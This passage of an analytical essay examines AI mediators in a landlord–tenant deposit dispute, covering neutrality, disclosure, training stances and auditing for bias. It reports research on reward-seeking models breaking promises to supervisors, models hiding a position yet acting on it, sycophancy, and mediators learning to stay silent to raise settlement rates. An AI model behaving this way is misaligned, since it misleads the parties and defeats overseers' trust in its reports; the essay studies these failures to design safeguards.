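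If the mediator gives an estimate only when both parties ask for it, one party's refusal can hint at what that party expects. When the tenant asks and the landlord objects, the tenant will suspect that the landlord expects a high figure, even though the mediator has said nothing. Asking each party in private doesn't help, because a tenant who said yes and receives no estimate knows that the landlord said no. The mediator can avoid most of this problem by asking both parties at the start, before either has much idea what the figure might be.

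### The tenant is about to accept £300

A tenant who needs the money today, or would gladly give up £600 to avoid a tribunal, has good reason to accept £300. But this tenant doesn't know that a tribunal might award far more.

Gibson, Thompson and Bazerman (1996), in *Shortcomings of Neutrality in Mediation*, propose that mediators push for an agreement only when there is a positive bargaining zone, a range of deals that both parties would prefer to no deal. One party's ignorance can create such a zone. Suppose the landlord would pay up to £600 and the tenant, expecting little from a tribunal, would accept anything over £250. Any figure in between looks like a good settlement. If learning about the rule on wear raised the tenant's minimum to £700, the zone would disappear. A mediator that cares only about reaching agreements, like the neutral one in Kydd's model, therefore has a reason not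 to mention the rule.

At a minimum, the mediator must make sure the tenant knows the rule on wear and knows that a tribunal could award more than £300. It may still withhold the £900 figure. Calling £300 "a reasonable compromise" would be deceptive, and so would drafting an agreement in which the tenant confirms that they considered the likely award.

A general suggestion to get advice is probably too weak if the tenant has seen it in every dispute and learned to ignore it. The mediator could instead promise both parties at the start that it will warn either of them before they accept a deal more than £250 worse for them than its estimate. The £300 offer would trigger this warning, and the tenant would learn that the estimate was above £550. This reveals part of the mediator's position, but the parties agreed to it in advance. The mediator must give the warning only about real offers. If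 the tenant could test hypothetical ones, a warning at £640 and none at £660 would reveal that the estimate was between £890 and £910.

If the landlord has admitted the carpet's age in caucus, the mediator would break that confidence by suddenly hinting that the tenant should ask about it. The mediator can instead give every tenant the same list of questions at the start, including one about the carpet's age. The landlord can then answer truthfully, refuse, or lie, but the tenant will at least know what to ask.

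### One party is frightened

In caucus, the tenant writes that the landlord has been waiting outside her new workplace, and that she will sign anything to make him stop. The mediator can keep its estimate to itself, and it must not tell the landlord what she has said. But it must tell her that she can leave without signing, and where she can get help. It should also stop the mediation if she can't decide freely. Stulberg's first condition for a just mediation is that each participant can make an autonomous choice, so neutrality gives the mediator no reason to continue.

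The landlord will want to know why the talks have ended. A human mediator might invent a scheduling problem, and an AI could invent a technical fault, but both would be lies. The mediator can avoid lying by telling both parties at the start that it sometimes ends sessions without giving a reason. It would have to end sessions this way for a variety of reasons, or landlords would soon learn what an unexplained ending meant.

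The mediator would also deceive the tenant by letting the session continue while assuring her that any agreement will be voluntary. Software that reads only text will miss some cases like this, because it can't see one party glance at the other before answering.

Preparation may help people who feel overwhelmed but are not in danger. In the panel discussion that Mayer and colleagues published, Mayer described a study of child protection cases in Alaska that randomly assigned some families to spend three hours with the mediator before the session. Their mediations had better discussions and longer-lasting agreements. An AI mediator could offer this time cheaply to both parties, although the Alaska families spent it with a human mediator.

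### The parties differ only in their values

Suppose both parties have taken advice and agree that the tenant would get £900. But two years ago the tenant fell ill and paid the rent three months late, and the landlord never complained. The landlord thinks a grateful tenant would now let him keep more of the deposit, while the tenant thinks kindness doesn't have to be repaid.

Neither side has the evidence against it here, so the mediator has no error to correct and can give both views equal space without creating false balance. It can keep any opinion about gratitude to itself, as long as it doesn't deny having one if asked. It must describe both views in terms their holders would accept, and it should point out that the facts and the law are no longer in dispute, so that the parties know what they still have to decide. It would deceive them if it presented its own preference as what the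 law requires or what most people think.

### When help looks like favouritism

A mediator can also go wrong by helping. Garcia and colleagues were filming a small-claims mediation when one party accused the mediator of bias. Sheila claimed that Doreen had kept a CD player and $250 that Sheila had lent her. The mediator asked Sheila to begin by saying what had been going on, then asked Doreen to respond to what Sheila had said and tell what happened "as she sees it". The mediator also said more than once that the dispute must be stressful for Sheila, and Doreen asked why nobody thought it was stressful for her. The mediator denied taking sides, she and Doreen argued about it, and the session ended.

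Garcia and colleagues don't say whether the mediator was biased. They suspect she thought Sheila, who was fidgeting and speaking in a monotone, would find it harder to take part, and that she therefore gave Sheila extra support without saying so. They suggest telling both parties about such help in advance, which would have let Doreen agree to it or ask for some herself. An AI mediator that helps a tenant write more clearly could tell the landlord that it offers the same help to both.

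Scholars also disagree about whether neutrality requires support of this kind. Janet Rifkin, Jonathan Millen and Sara Cobb argued that neutrality combines impartiality with "equidistance", which involves supporting each party in turn, and that the two conflict. Feer (1992), in *On Toward a New Discourse for Mediation*, disputed that equidistance is part of neutrality. If Feer is right, the mediator needs a reason other than neutrality for giving Sheila extra support.

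Accurate corrections can also favour one side. Suppose that in 100 deposit disputes, landlords misstate the law in their own favour 60 times and tenants do so 20 times. A mediator that corrects every mistake will help tenants three times as often as landlords. To make the numbers equal, it would have to let 40 of the landlords' mistakes stand, which would be false balance. But a mediator that corrected 54 of the landlords' 60 mistakes and only 10 of the tenants' 20 would be biased, even if every correction it made was accurate. Judging whether a mediator is even-handed therefore requires looking at the mistakes it let pass as well as those it corrected.

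A rule can be lopsided in the same way without anyone intending it. For example, a mediator might warn a party whenever an offer is less than half or more than one and a half times the mediator's estimate. If the estimate is £900, the mediator would warn the tenant about offers below £450 and the landlord about offers above £1,350. Since the deposit is £1,200, the rule would never protect the landlord. The £250 rule does better, because the mediator would also warn a landlord who was about to return more than £1,150.

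### How people react to an AI that will not say

A mediator that openly declines to share its view may still lose people's trust. *When and Why "Staying Out of It" Backfires in Moral and Political Disagreements* (Silver and Shaw, 2022) reports eleven experiments with 4,383 participants on how people judge someone who won't take a side. Participants often trusted such a person less than one who openly disagreed with them, because they assumed the person was hiding disagreement. This happened only when staying out of it seemed strategic, not when the person seemed to hold a genuine middle position or had no reason to manage others' impressions.

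The experiments were about people, but they suggest a problem for an AI mediator that withholds its estimate. The landlord and the tenant could each conclude that it favours the other. The mediator should look less strategic if it explains why it withholds its estimate before the dispute develops than if it waits until somebody asks an awkward question.

Research on AI suggests that the wording of a refusal matters too. In *"As an AI Language Model, I Cannot"* (2024), Wester and colleagues compared several ways for a language model to refuse a request. Participants found a brief refusal without explanation the most frustrating and least useful, and they generally liked refusals that steered them towards something the model could do instead. In the deposit dispute, the mediator could follow its refusal by offering to explain the rule on wear or to find a housing adviser.

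People seem to like hedging more when the question is political. In *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations*, Westwood, Grimmer and Hall (2025) asked more than 10,000 Americans to judge 24 models' answers to political questions. When the researchers told the models to be neutral, the answers expressed more ambivalence and people saw them as less slanted. Republicans also became slightly more interested in using the models.

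That is encouraging for disputes about values, where ambivalence can be an honest answer. It is also a warning for developers, because people who reward a model for sounding balanced may do so even when the evidence is one-sided. The tenant who is about to accept £300 might well rate a mediator highly for saying both sides have a point, with no way of knowing how much money that answer had cost them.

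## How each stance could be trained into a language model

A developer who wants a mediator to correct a landlord's mistake about the law but keep its own £900 estimate to itself has to train a language model to do both. Training has two stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text. In post-training, developers adjust it with example answers and with rewards for good ones. They would normally add a stance in post-training, but by then the model has absorbed many opinions. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) compared several open models' training data with their answers on eight policy issues, and found a strong correlation (r = 0.88) between the stances in the data and those the models expressed.

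### How stable a model's opinions are

Many things can change the opinion a model gives. *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026) lists some that earlier studies identified, including the wording of the question, the format of the answer, the order of the options, the role the model has been told to play and what it knows about the user.

*Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine models on 24 issues, prompting them in several ways. In 118 of the 216 model-issue pairs (55%), the stance never changed. Stances were much less stable on disputes between countries that speak different languages, as in the Israeli–Palestinian conflict. In 36.7% of those cases, the model took opposite sides in the two languages. Stray gives the example of a model whose answer about which country Nagorno-Karabakh belongs to depends on whether the question is in Armenian or Azerbaijani.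 A mediator that met each side separately, in its own language, could tell both that the land was theirs.

Language also affects what a model writes when someone asks it to be neutral. In *Clash of Languages*, Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026) had 11 models write for, against and neutrally about 14 topics in 16 languages. They then measured where each neutral passage fell between the same model's for and against versions. Language accounted for 62% of the systematic variation in position, and the choice of model for 12%. But 88% of all the variation was between prompts that shared the same model, language and topic. Some of that is expected, because the prompts also asked for different genres and aspects of the topic.

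*Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?* (2025), however, found few differences across five Western languages and many between models. Amayuelas and colleagues covered nine language families, which may partly explain the different results.

For a mediator, the most worrying kind of instability is agreeing with whoever is talking. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (Nogueira, Bonás et al., 2026) tested 13 AI assistants on 38 topics in Brazilian Portuguese. Another model played a user who agreed with a claim, disagreed with it or was undecided. The median assistant mirrored the user on 50% of topics when the user kept asking for its opinion, and on 79% when the user argued a side without ever asking.

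When the landlord and tenant in a deposit dispute each argue their side in caucus, a model that behaves like the median assistant would often concede points to both, and each would arrive at the joint session believing the mediator agreed with them. This is not inevitable, since Claude Haiku 4.5 mirrored the arguing user on only 8% of topics and Kimi K2 on 24%.

Some of the opinions researchers report in models may come from how they ask. *Mind the Gap* (2026) asked 24 models to state their preferences and let them answer "depends" or "equal preference" instead of forcing a choice. The models gave one of these answers between 48% and 100% of the time, so a model may have no settled view on many questions. But a model with no settled view on carpets can still write summaries that favour tenants.

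### Whether training removes a lean or only the statement of it

Post-training changes how models respond to political prompts. *The Neutral Mask* (Tam, 2026) compared Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, before and after this stage. The earlier version completed "Abortion access in America should be" with "a right, not a privilege". The later version's response described the topic as complex and sensitive and set out arguments on both sides.

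Tam also examined the model's internal activity, in which earlier work had found a direction that separates the tweets of Republican members of Congress from those of Democrats. Across 84 prompts, post-training cut the spread of the model's scores along this direction to less than a third of what it had been. Five internal features linked to recognisable political content were active on some prompts before post-training and on none afterwards. When Tam strengthened two of these features, the version from before post-training wrote partisan text, while the post-trained version stayed balanced. But the direction was still there, and in the earlier work, shifting the post-trained model's activity along it had reversed the model's stances. Tam concludes that post-training disconnected the partisan structure from the output without removing it.

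This finding comes from one small model, and it is less alarming for mediation than the word "mask" suggests. A model that can tell a Republican's tweet from a Democrat's has knowledge that a mediator needs, much as a housing mediator needs to know how landlords argue. The structure is a problem only if it affects what the model does.

*Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) provides more direct evidence. The researchers told a model to answer as a Democrat or a Republican, and its written reasoning mentioned this identity in 18% to 89% of cases. When they also told the model never to mention the identity, it never did, but the identity influenced its decisions at least as much as before. The experiment shows that a model can fully obey an instruction to keep quiet about a position and still act on it. It does not show that every model has a hidden position, because the researchers supplied this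 one.

### Building a mediator with no position

A developer who wants a mediator with no position could build a system that drafts statements from what the parties say, instead of asking a model for its own judgment. The Habermas Machine, for example, writes many candidate statements, predicts how each participant would rank them, and counts the predicted rankings as votes. The model's own views can still influence each of these steps.

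**Writing the candidates.** The vote can only select a settlement that the model has written. Suppose a model drafts 32 settlements for the £1,200 deposit dispute and, because it leans towards landlords, none gives the tenant more than £800. The tenant then cannot get £900, however fair the vote is. The wording can also favour one side, for instance if most drafts call the marks on the wall "damage". Tessler, Bakker and colleagues took no steps to make their candidates diverse, beyond preventing exact duplicates. In a dispute about money, ordinary code could list the sums between the parties' last two offers in steps of £50, and the model would write only the text around each sum.

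**Predicting the rankings.** The reward model learns from its training data what people will accept. If the landlords in that data mostly rented out a single flat and wanted the dispute over, the model may predict that this landlord will pay £750 when their limit is £700. The landlord can still reject the draft, but the error will favour tenants in every dispute with a similar landlord. More data of the same kind would make the model more confident without correcting the error.

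**Counting the votes.** With only one landlord and one tenant, a vote cannot choose between two sums, so the tie-breaking rule decides the proposal. Proposing the midpoint of their last offers helps whichever party made the more extreme offer. A random choice favours neither party, but one of them could find the resulting sum absurd.

In a larger group, the result can depend on which voting rule the designers chose. In the earlier example, the Schulze method picked the majority's favourite, while a points rule picked a compromise.

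A developer can therefore build a system that never estimates an award, and can truthfully tell the parties so, but building one whose proposals don't lean in any direction is much harder.

### Training a mediator to withhold its position

The easiest way to get a model to withhold its opinion is to write rules in its system prompt, the instructions that a company places before every conversation. The deposit mediator's rules might forbid it to volunteer its estimate, but require it to admit to having one if asked and to correct mistakes about the law in front of both parties.

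Written rules have had mixed results. In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave Claude models Anthropic's published instructions on political even-handedness. The models' tone became more consistent across opposing sides, but their helpfulness fell by about as much. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), telling models to be "neutral and unbiased" did very little to stop them from favouring themselves. A rule such as "admit that you have an estimate" should be easier to follow than "be unbiased", because it describes a specific action.

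**Example dialogues** are a more lasting method. The developer collects several thousand conversations in which a mediator behaves as it should, and trains the model to imitate them. Many assistants tend to answer questions about controversial issues with a reply that Nogueira and colleagues word as "as an AI, I don't hold personal opinions". The dialogues have to replace this habit, because a mediator with £900 in its working notes would be concealing its opinion if it gave that reply.

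The dialogues should also include many cases in which the notes contain no estimate and the mediator says so. Otherwise the model may learn to say "I have an estimate and will not share it" even when it has none. Each dialogue in which the tenant has the better case should have a matching one in which the landlord does, so that the examples show the mediator being equally patient with both parties and asking them equally hard questions.

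*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) trains a model on slanted examples. The researchers created 3,240 pairs of political prompts and generated answers in four editorial styles, from strongly progressive to strongly conservative. They trained a model on these answers, each labelled with its slant, then asked it for an answer labelled "UNBIASED", a label it had not seen in training. They hypothesized that a model that has learned what the labels mean can extrapolate to a new one. To check that the labels matter, they also trained one model without labels and another with the labels shuffled. A developer could label mediation transcripts in the same way, from "landlord's advocate" to "tenant's advocate", but this would also teach the model to write as an advocate on request, which a party in caucus might exploit.

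**Rewards** can train behaviour that is hard to write down as examples. Phan and colleagues use another model as a grader, which compares each answer on a political topic with one left-leaning and one right-leaning text and gives the most credit to an answer midway between them. The grader also looks for 38 specific techniques, such as adding caveats to only one side's claims. On other prompts, it rewards the model being trained for giving real help whichever side the request comes from.

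With about 500 prompts of each kind, this training raised a small open model's score for balanced treatment from 21% to 62% and its helpfulness score from 52% to 95%. Both final scores were higher than those of any leading model in the comparison. A different company's model did the final scoring, so the trained model had not simply learned the quirks of one grader.

For the deposit mediator, one comparison text would argue for the landlord and the other for the tenant. Phan and colleagues warn that if the pair is lopsided, the model learns to treat the imbalance as balanced. A weak argument for the landlord would move the midpoint towards the tenant. The midpoint is also the wrong target when one party is misstating the law, and the method is meant only for questions the two sides can legitimately dispute.

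That training used single answers, so it could miss a mediator that writes balanced messages but asks only the landlord for receipts. To catch this, the grader would need to see both caucuses and the joint session, and to score how the mediator divides its questions as well as its tone.

### Training a mediator to declare a position

A developer could make a mediator with a declared position by giving the model a persona, which is a description of who it is and what it stands for. For example, a tenants' union might write that the mediator works for the union, believes landlords should pay for ordinary wear and tear, and tells both parties this at the start.

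Giving a model a persona changes its opinions by an unpredictable amount. *Revisiting Noise in Natural Language Processing for Computational Social Science* (2025) found that personas shifted models' answers to survey questions, that some kinds of persona (such as those based on gender, class and political orientation) had more effect than others, and that some models were easier to steer. Two companies could give the same persona to different models and end up with mediators that lean by very different amounts.

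Further training on examples should make the stance firmer, but the stance can spread to other subjects. *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that training a model on right-leaning texts about race also shifted its views on the economy. A mediator that had learned to side with tenants about carpets might start siding with them about unpaid rent, which its declaration did not cover. The researchers traced the spread to neurons that affect political stance in general. Freezing about 5% of the model's neurons during training reduced the spread by only 20%.

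The declaration is useful to the parties only if it matches what the mediator does. Nogueira and colleagues compared how each assistant behaved when asked for its opinion and when drawn into an argument. Its behavior differed on 24% to 74% of topics, depending on the assistant. Mistral Large 3 had the lowest figure, but mainly because it mirrored the user both times, so a low figure isn't necessarily good. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) cites another study that found a substantial gap between the values models state and the actions they choose.

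The union's mediator could fail in the same way. It might announce at the start that it sides with tenants, then, after an hour with a persistent landlord, propose that the tenant pay for a new carpet. To prevent this, the developer could have other models play stubborn landlords and tenants, and penalise the mediator whenever its proposals don't fit the side it declared.

Training a model to match its declaration is easier if the declaration is narrow. If the model promises not to propose charging a tenant for ordinary wear, for example, a grader can check each proposal against that promise, at least when it is clear what counts as wear. A developer could instead measure how the finished model behaves and write a declaration to fit. That avoids training the stance, but the declaration could become false whenever the developer updated the model.

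### Maximum equal approval as a training target

Stray's proposal for controversial questions, maximum equal approval, could be used to train a mediator that takes no side. The developer would measure whether people on each side approve of an answer. Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) turned the idea into a formal objective and tested it in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*.

Let *s*_A(*y*) and *s*_B(*y*) be the approval that answer *y* gets from sides A and B. First discard every answer that some other answer beats, meaning that the other does at least as well with both sides and better with one. Call the set of remaining answers P. The best answer is the one in P with the smallest gap between the sides:

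*y*\* = arg min { |*s*_A(*y*) − *s*_B(*y*)| : *y* is in P }

Suppose landlords and tenants rate three answers to the question of whether a landlord should forgive small marks on a wall. The numbers are invented.

| Answer | Landlords who approve | Tenants who approve | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argues that tenants should pay | 80% | 30% | 50 |
| Gives the best argument for each side | 66% | 62% | 4 |
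| Says only that the matter is complex | 45% | 45% | 0 |

The rule discards the answer about complexity, even though it has the smallest gap, because both groups prefer the answer with both arguments. Of the two that remain, the rule chooses the answer with both arguments because it has the smaller gap. Stray's original wording required exactly equal approval. Under a strict reading, the empty answer about complexity would have been chosen if these three were the only options.

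To train a model on this objective, a developer would first survey both groups, then train a reward model to predict each group's approval of new answers. Reinforcement learning would then adjust the language model to produce answers that score higher. The score could be the lower of the two approval rates, which in theory is highest for the same answer that the objective favors. With few candidate answers, choosing the highest score and choosing the smallest gap between the groups can give different results. If one answer gets 80% and 60% approval and another gets 59% and 61%, the first has the higher score but the second has the smaller gap. Choosing the second would lower approval by 21 points in one group and raise it by only one point in the other.

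Stray and colleagues asked 7,434 Americans to rate AI answers about 20 issues, such as abortion and gun control, on a scale from 0 to 1. An answer with one paragraph for each side averaged 0.68 among people on the more conservative side of an issue and 0.69 among those on the more liberal side. On 60% of the issues, it was the best of the eight answers tested. People gave about 0.75 to an answer written entirely for their own side, so the balanced answer's ratings were less than 10% lower on average. The drop was much larger on some issues, including 26% among opponents of legal abortion.

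This is encouraging for a mediator that has to describe a dispute to both parties, but it provides no evidence about whether they would settle.

**When one side is wrong.** Stray and colleagues chose questions about values, such as whether to tax carbon, and avoided questions of fact, where the rule can choose false balance. Suppose a landlord asks whether the law lets them charge the full price of a new carpet for an old one. The correct answer, that it usually doesn't, might get 30% approval from landlords and 90% from tenants. The wrong answer, that it does, might get 85% and 15%. "Opinions differ" might get 62% and 60%. None of these beats another with both groups, so the rule chooses "opinions differ".

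Stray and colleagues hope that each side will mark down misleading arguments from the other, which would favour accurate answers. That may work when both sides know the facts, but it will not help if most landlords sincerely believe the mistake. Stray's original proposal suggests that a model talking to a flat-earther should perhaps include the best arguments for a flat Earth, in the hope that the better arguments win. A mediator can't rely on that hope when a tenant is about to sign. It would be safer to remove inaccurate answers before anyone votes and apply the approval rule only to the rest. Somebody then has to decide what is accurate, which is fairly easy when there is a statute but much harder when the two sides dispute the history of a war.

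**People can game the ratings.** In the example about marks on a wall, suppose a landlords' association persuades its members to reject every answer except the one that favours them. Landlords' approval of the other two answers falls to 10%. The answer with both arguments now beats the one about complexity, but its gap has grown to 52 points. The one-sided answer wins because its gap is 50 points. Scoring each answer by the lower of its two approval rates would also choose the one-sided answer, whose lower rate is 30%, compared with 10% for the others.

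A developer could make this harder by secretly surveying a random sample of landlords instead of letting an association supply the raters. Stray points out that someone could also plant text in the training data to make a fringe view look popular enough to count as a side. Tech and Social Cohesion's *The AI changed my mind. Should it?* (2025), a peacebuilder's response to the proposal, adds that groups with better access to developers could have more say in what the system treats as neutral. In housing, a national landlords' association is more likely to have that access than a tenant with one deposit at stake.

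### What the rewards may teach instead

Whatever the stance, a reward measures only part of what the developer wants, and training can improve that part while making the rest worse.

A model that learns from approval or balance may discover that it is safest to say nothing of substance. Phan and colleagues report that rewarding balance alone pushes a model towards hedging, refusals and "both sides" answers. They therefore multiply the two scores:

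reward = balance × helpfulness

Multiplying the scores for balance and helpfulness gives an evasive answer with 1 for balance and 0 for helpfulness a reward of 0, whereas adding them would give it half the maximum. An answer with 0.8 for each gets 0.64 when the scores are multiplied.

Drafted agreements need the same protection. "Both parties want a fair outcome" might win 95% approval from both landlords and tenants, while "the landlord will return £700 by Friday" might get 60% from each. Selecting for maximum equal approval would favour the first draft, because both groups approve of it more. Multiplying approval by a score for whether the draft sets a sum and a date would reduce the first draft's score to zero.

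**Pressure to settle** is a danger when a developer rewards agreements. *ProMediConv* (2026), a benchmark for AI mediators in legal disputes, includes a mediator trained by reinforcement learning on simulated cases. After each exchange, a language model judges how close the mediation is to completion, and the reward is the average of several such judgments. Averaging makes the reward steadier, but it can't add anything that all the judgments leave out, such as whether a tenant understood what they were giving up.

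Suppose that explaining the rule on ordinary wear lowers the share of cases that settle from 90% to 50%, because some tenants stop accepting £300. If the mediator gets a reward of 1 for each settlement, its average reward is 0.9 when it keeps quiet about the rule and 0.5 when it explains it. It will learn to keep quiet, which favours landlords, although nobody told it to favour them.

Hale and Gratch told the mediators in their jersey experiment to help the parties reach an agreement, and one that benefited both sides. A reward could reflect both goals. *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research* (2025) asks each simulated disputant whether it accepts the outcome, and separately how well the agreement meets its core expectations, telling it not to answer just to seem cooperative. Asking both questions would catch a party who gave in under pressure, but not a tenant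 who is delighted with £300 because they never heard of the rule.

A better reward would count only settlements that both parties still accept after learning what a tribunal would probably have awarded. If they still accept 30% of the settlements reached when the mediator stays silent, and 90% of those reached after it explains the rule, the expected reward is 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27 for staying silent and 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 for explaining, so the mediator now does better by explaining.

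**Pleasing the grader** is harder to prevent, because it can look exactly like good behaviour. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model does what its developers intend or what it believes will score well. These are usually the same, so the researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, separated them. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from a training run without safety training and made two copies of each. They trained one copy on thousands of invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task, while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The documents for the other copy reversed these preferences.

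The copies were then given a programming task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. A version from late in the run broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finishing, and 9% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. Further reinforcement learning had made the model more responsive to what it had learned about the grader.

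The models that companies release do go through safety training, and most of the tests involved writing code, so these rates are weak evidence of how often a deployed mediator would break its word, though the same mechanism could still affect it. Say a developer rewards a mediator for keeping its promise to warn a tenant before they accept a deal more than £250 worse than its estimate. A model whose goal is to keep the promise and a model whose goal is to satisfy the grader would both give the warning throughout training. Once in use, the second might infer that the company now judges it by its settlement rate, and let the tenant accept a deal £300 worse than its estimate without a warning. More training examples may not help, because a model that correctly predicts what the grader will reward will score well on those too.

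The developer can enforce a promise this simple with ordinary code instead of relying on the model's motives. The code can compare each offer with the estimate in the mediator's notes and send the warning itself. The model could still undermine this check by recording a lower estimate, so the code would also need to save the estimate before the parties start making offers.

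## How to test whether a mediator's stance is real

Ordinary code can save a mediator's estimate and send the warnings the mediator promised, but it can't show whether the mediator's questions, summaries and proposals favour one party. An auditor would have to test for that. In the £1,200 deposit dispute, the mediator might have no lean. It might have privately estimated an award of £900 but treat both parties as it would have without the estimate. Or it might let that estimate affect how it runs the talks, for instance by pressing only the landlord for receipts.

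Asking the mediator which of these it is won't settle the matter. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the model is less honest under pressure than recent Claude models. It more often follows system prompt instructions to assert something it knows to be false, if it judges the harm to be low. If a company instructed such a model to tell parties it had no view, the model might well say so even if it had one.

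If the mediator keeps working notes, the auditor can change the estimate in them and see whether the mediator behaves differently. The auditor stops a simulated session just after the mediator writes "£900", replaces the figure with "£400", and lets the session continue. If the questions and proposals stay the same over many sessions, the withheld estimate is harmless. Some changes are legitimate, such as a promised warning about a bad offer. The experiment will miss an estimate the mediator never wrote down, and models can act on information they have been told not to mention.

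### The swap test

A swap test gives the mediator the same dispute twice. In the simplest version, the auditor swaps the parties' characteristics between runs and leaves the facts unchanged. For example, the landlord writes polished paragraphs and the tenant writes short, misspelt messages in the first run, and they trade styles in the second. The mediator should propose the same payment both times.

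Finding a lean towards landlords in general requires exchanging the sides. In one version the tenant has the stronger evidence, and in the other the landlord has evidence that is just as strong. Let *x* be the percentage of the deposit that the mediator proposes for the tenant in the first version, and *y* the percentage it proposes for the tenant in the second. If the mediator treats the sides alike, *x* and *y* add up to 100, so

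lean towards tenants = (*x* + *y* − 100) / 2

With 76% and 26%, the lean is 1 percentage point, or £12 on this deposit.

One pair proves nothing, because the evidence never matches exactly and a language model may answer the same file differently on different days. Suppose the measured lean has a standard deviation of 15 points from pair to pair. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true lean of *d* points at the 5% significance level, the auditor needs

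*n* = ((1.96 + 0.84) × 15 / *d*)²

pairs. For a 1-point lean that is 42², or about 1,760. A lean of £30, or 2.5 points, would need only about 280. No human mediator could sit through 1,760 pairs of disputes without noticing the repetition, but software can handle them as separate sessions.

If the measured average lean over 1,760 pairs were exactly zero, the 95% confidence interval would still run from 0.7 points in the landlords' favour to 0.7 in the tenants'. A lean of 0.7 points is worth £8.40 a dispute, or £8.4 million over a million disputes. An auditor should therefore publish the largest lean the test could not rule out, since "no bias found" might only mean that the test was too small to detect it.

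An average can also hide leans that cancel out. A mediator might favour landlords by 4 points when the tenant writes poor English and tenants by 4 points when the tenant writes well. To detect a 1-point lean in each of four kinds of dispute, the auditor needs about 7,000 pairs. These should cover different disputes, because rerunning the same ones averages out the model's randomness but not the mismatches in the evidence.

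A test that swaps the two sides has to account for the burden of proof. Under Britain's deposit protection schemes, the landlord has to prove the claim, so the tenant should win when the evidence is equally poor on both sides. A mediator that applied this rule correctly would score as leaning towards tenants on the formula above. The auditor could apply the same formula to past decisions by the schemes' adjudicators and compare the result with the mediator's. Swapping names or writing styles doesn't require this correction.

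### What the companies' political tests measure

AI companies already use a form of swap test for politics. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes one with 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. A pair might consist of a request for an essay supporting the Democrats' health policy and a request for one supporting the Republicans'. A language model acts as the grader and checks whether the two answers are equally helpful, detailed and well supported. The grader separately records how often the tested model acknowledges opposing views and how often it refuses.

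| Model | Even-handedness | Published |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | November 2025 |
| Grok 4 | 96% | November 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | November 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | November 2025 |
| GPT-5 | 89% | November 2025 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | November 2025 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 94.9% | September 2026 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 98.3% | September 2026 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 | 99% | October 2026 |

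The figures are not fully comparable because in 2025 some models had their usual system prompts and others had none, while both Mythos scores are for models without one. Anthropic found that a system prompt can noticeably change the result, so an auditor should test the mediator with the instructions the company actually gives it.

The 99% figure comes from *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026), a report by the machine-run site The Stochastic Parrot on a post by Anthropic. The site could not find out how many pairs were used, which grader judged them or what the margin of error was. It ran its own 36 pairs, and a grader from outside Anthropic judged two Claude models even-handed on 34 to 36 of them. Even a perfect score on 36 pairs is compatible with a true rate of about 90%.

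The choice of grader affects these scores. In Anthropic's 2025 test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed on 92% of the individual judgments about even-handedness, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed on 85%. But two graders that each passed 90% of pairs at random would agree 82% of the time. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer sounded helpful and neutral but did not do what the user had asked. A grader with that weakness would also pass an evasive mediator.

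For mediation, the larger problem is that the headline score doesn't show which side the mediator fails more often. A mediator that scored 95% might fail landlords and tenants equally often, or it might fail only tenants. The test also uses single answers, mostly about American politics, so it can't detect a mediator that starts out even-handed and gives way to the more persistent party an hour later.

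OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) comes closer to testing behaviour under pressure. Its roughly 500 prompts cover 100 topics, each with five questions that range from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. A grader looks for five faults:

- dismissing the user's view
- amplifying it
- stating a political opinion as the model's own
- covering one side more fully than the other
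- refusing without good reason

Bias scores run from 0 to 1, and lower is better. The worst-case scores were 0.138 for OpenAI's o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. Even the reference answers that OpenAI wrote as examples of objectivity scored above zero. The models stayed close to objective on calm questions but were less objective on emotionally charged ones, especially those with a liberal slant. Parties to a dispute are often angry, so an auditor who tests a mediator only with polite landlords and tenants will probably underestimate its bias.

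OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's real answers show signs of political bias. That estimate covers answers on every subject, including recipes and code. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) found that about 5.75% of American conversations with Claude touch on politics, policy or social issues. If ChatGPT's share is similar, the rate among its political answers could be as high as 0.17%. Every conversation with a mediator is about a dispute, so a company that reports a mediator's rate of bias should count only conversations about disputes.

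### Which way a draft tips

An auditor can test a mediator that drafts joint statements by giving it equally strong arguments from opposing sides. For example, the auditor collects arguments from landlords and tenants, has people from both groups rate their strength, and pairs each landlord's argument with a tenant's that has the same rating. The mediator receives a pair and writes a statement for both sides. Readers who don't know the test's purpose then place the statement on a scale from 0 (entirely the landlord's view) to 100 (entirely the tenant's). The auditor also reverses the order of the arguments in half the trials, because a model may give more weight to whatever it reads first or last.

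Suppose several hundred drafts average 56. The mediator may lean towards tenants, or the readers may be wrong about where the middle is. To help tell which, the readers can also rate statements that people wrote from the same opinions. If those average 56 too, the mediator is no more slanted than human drafters.

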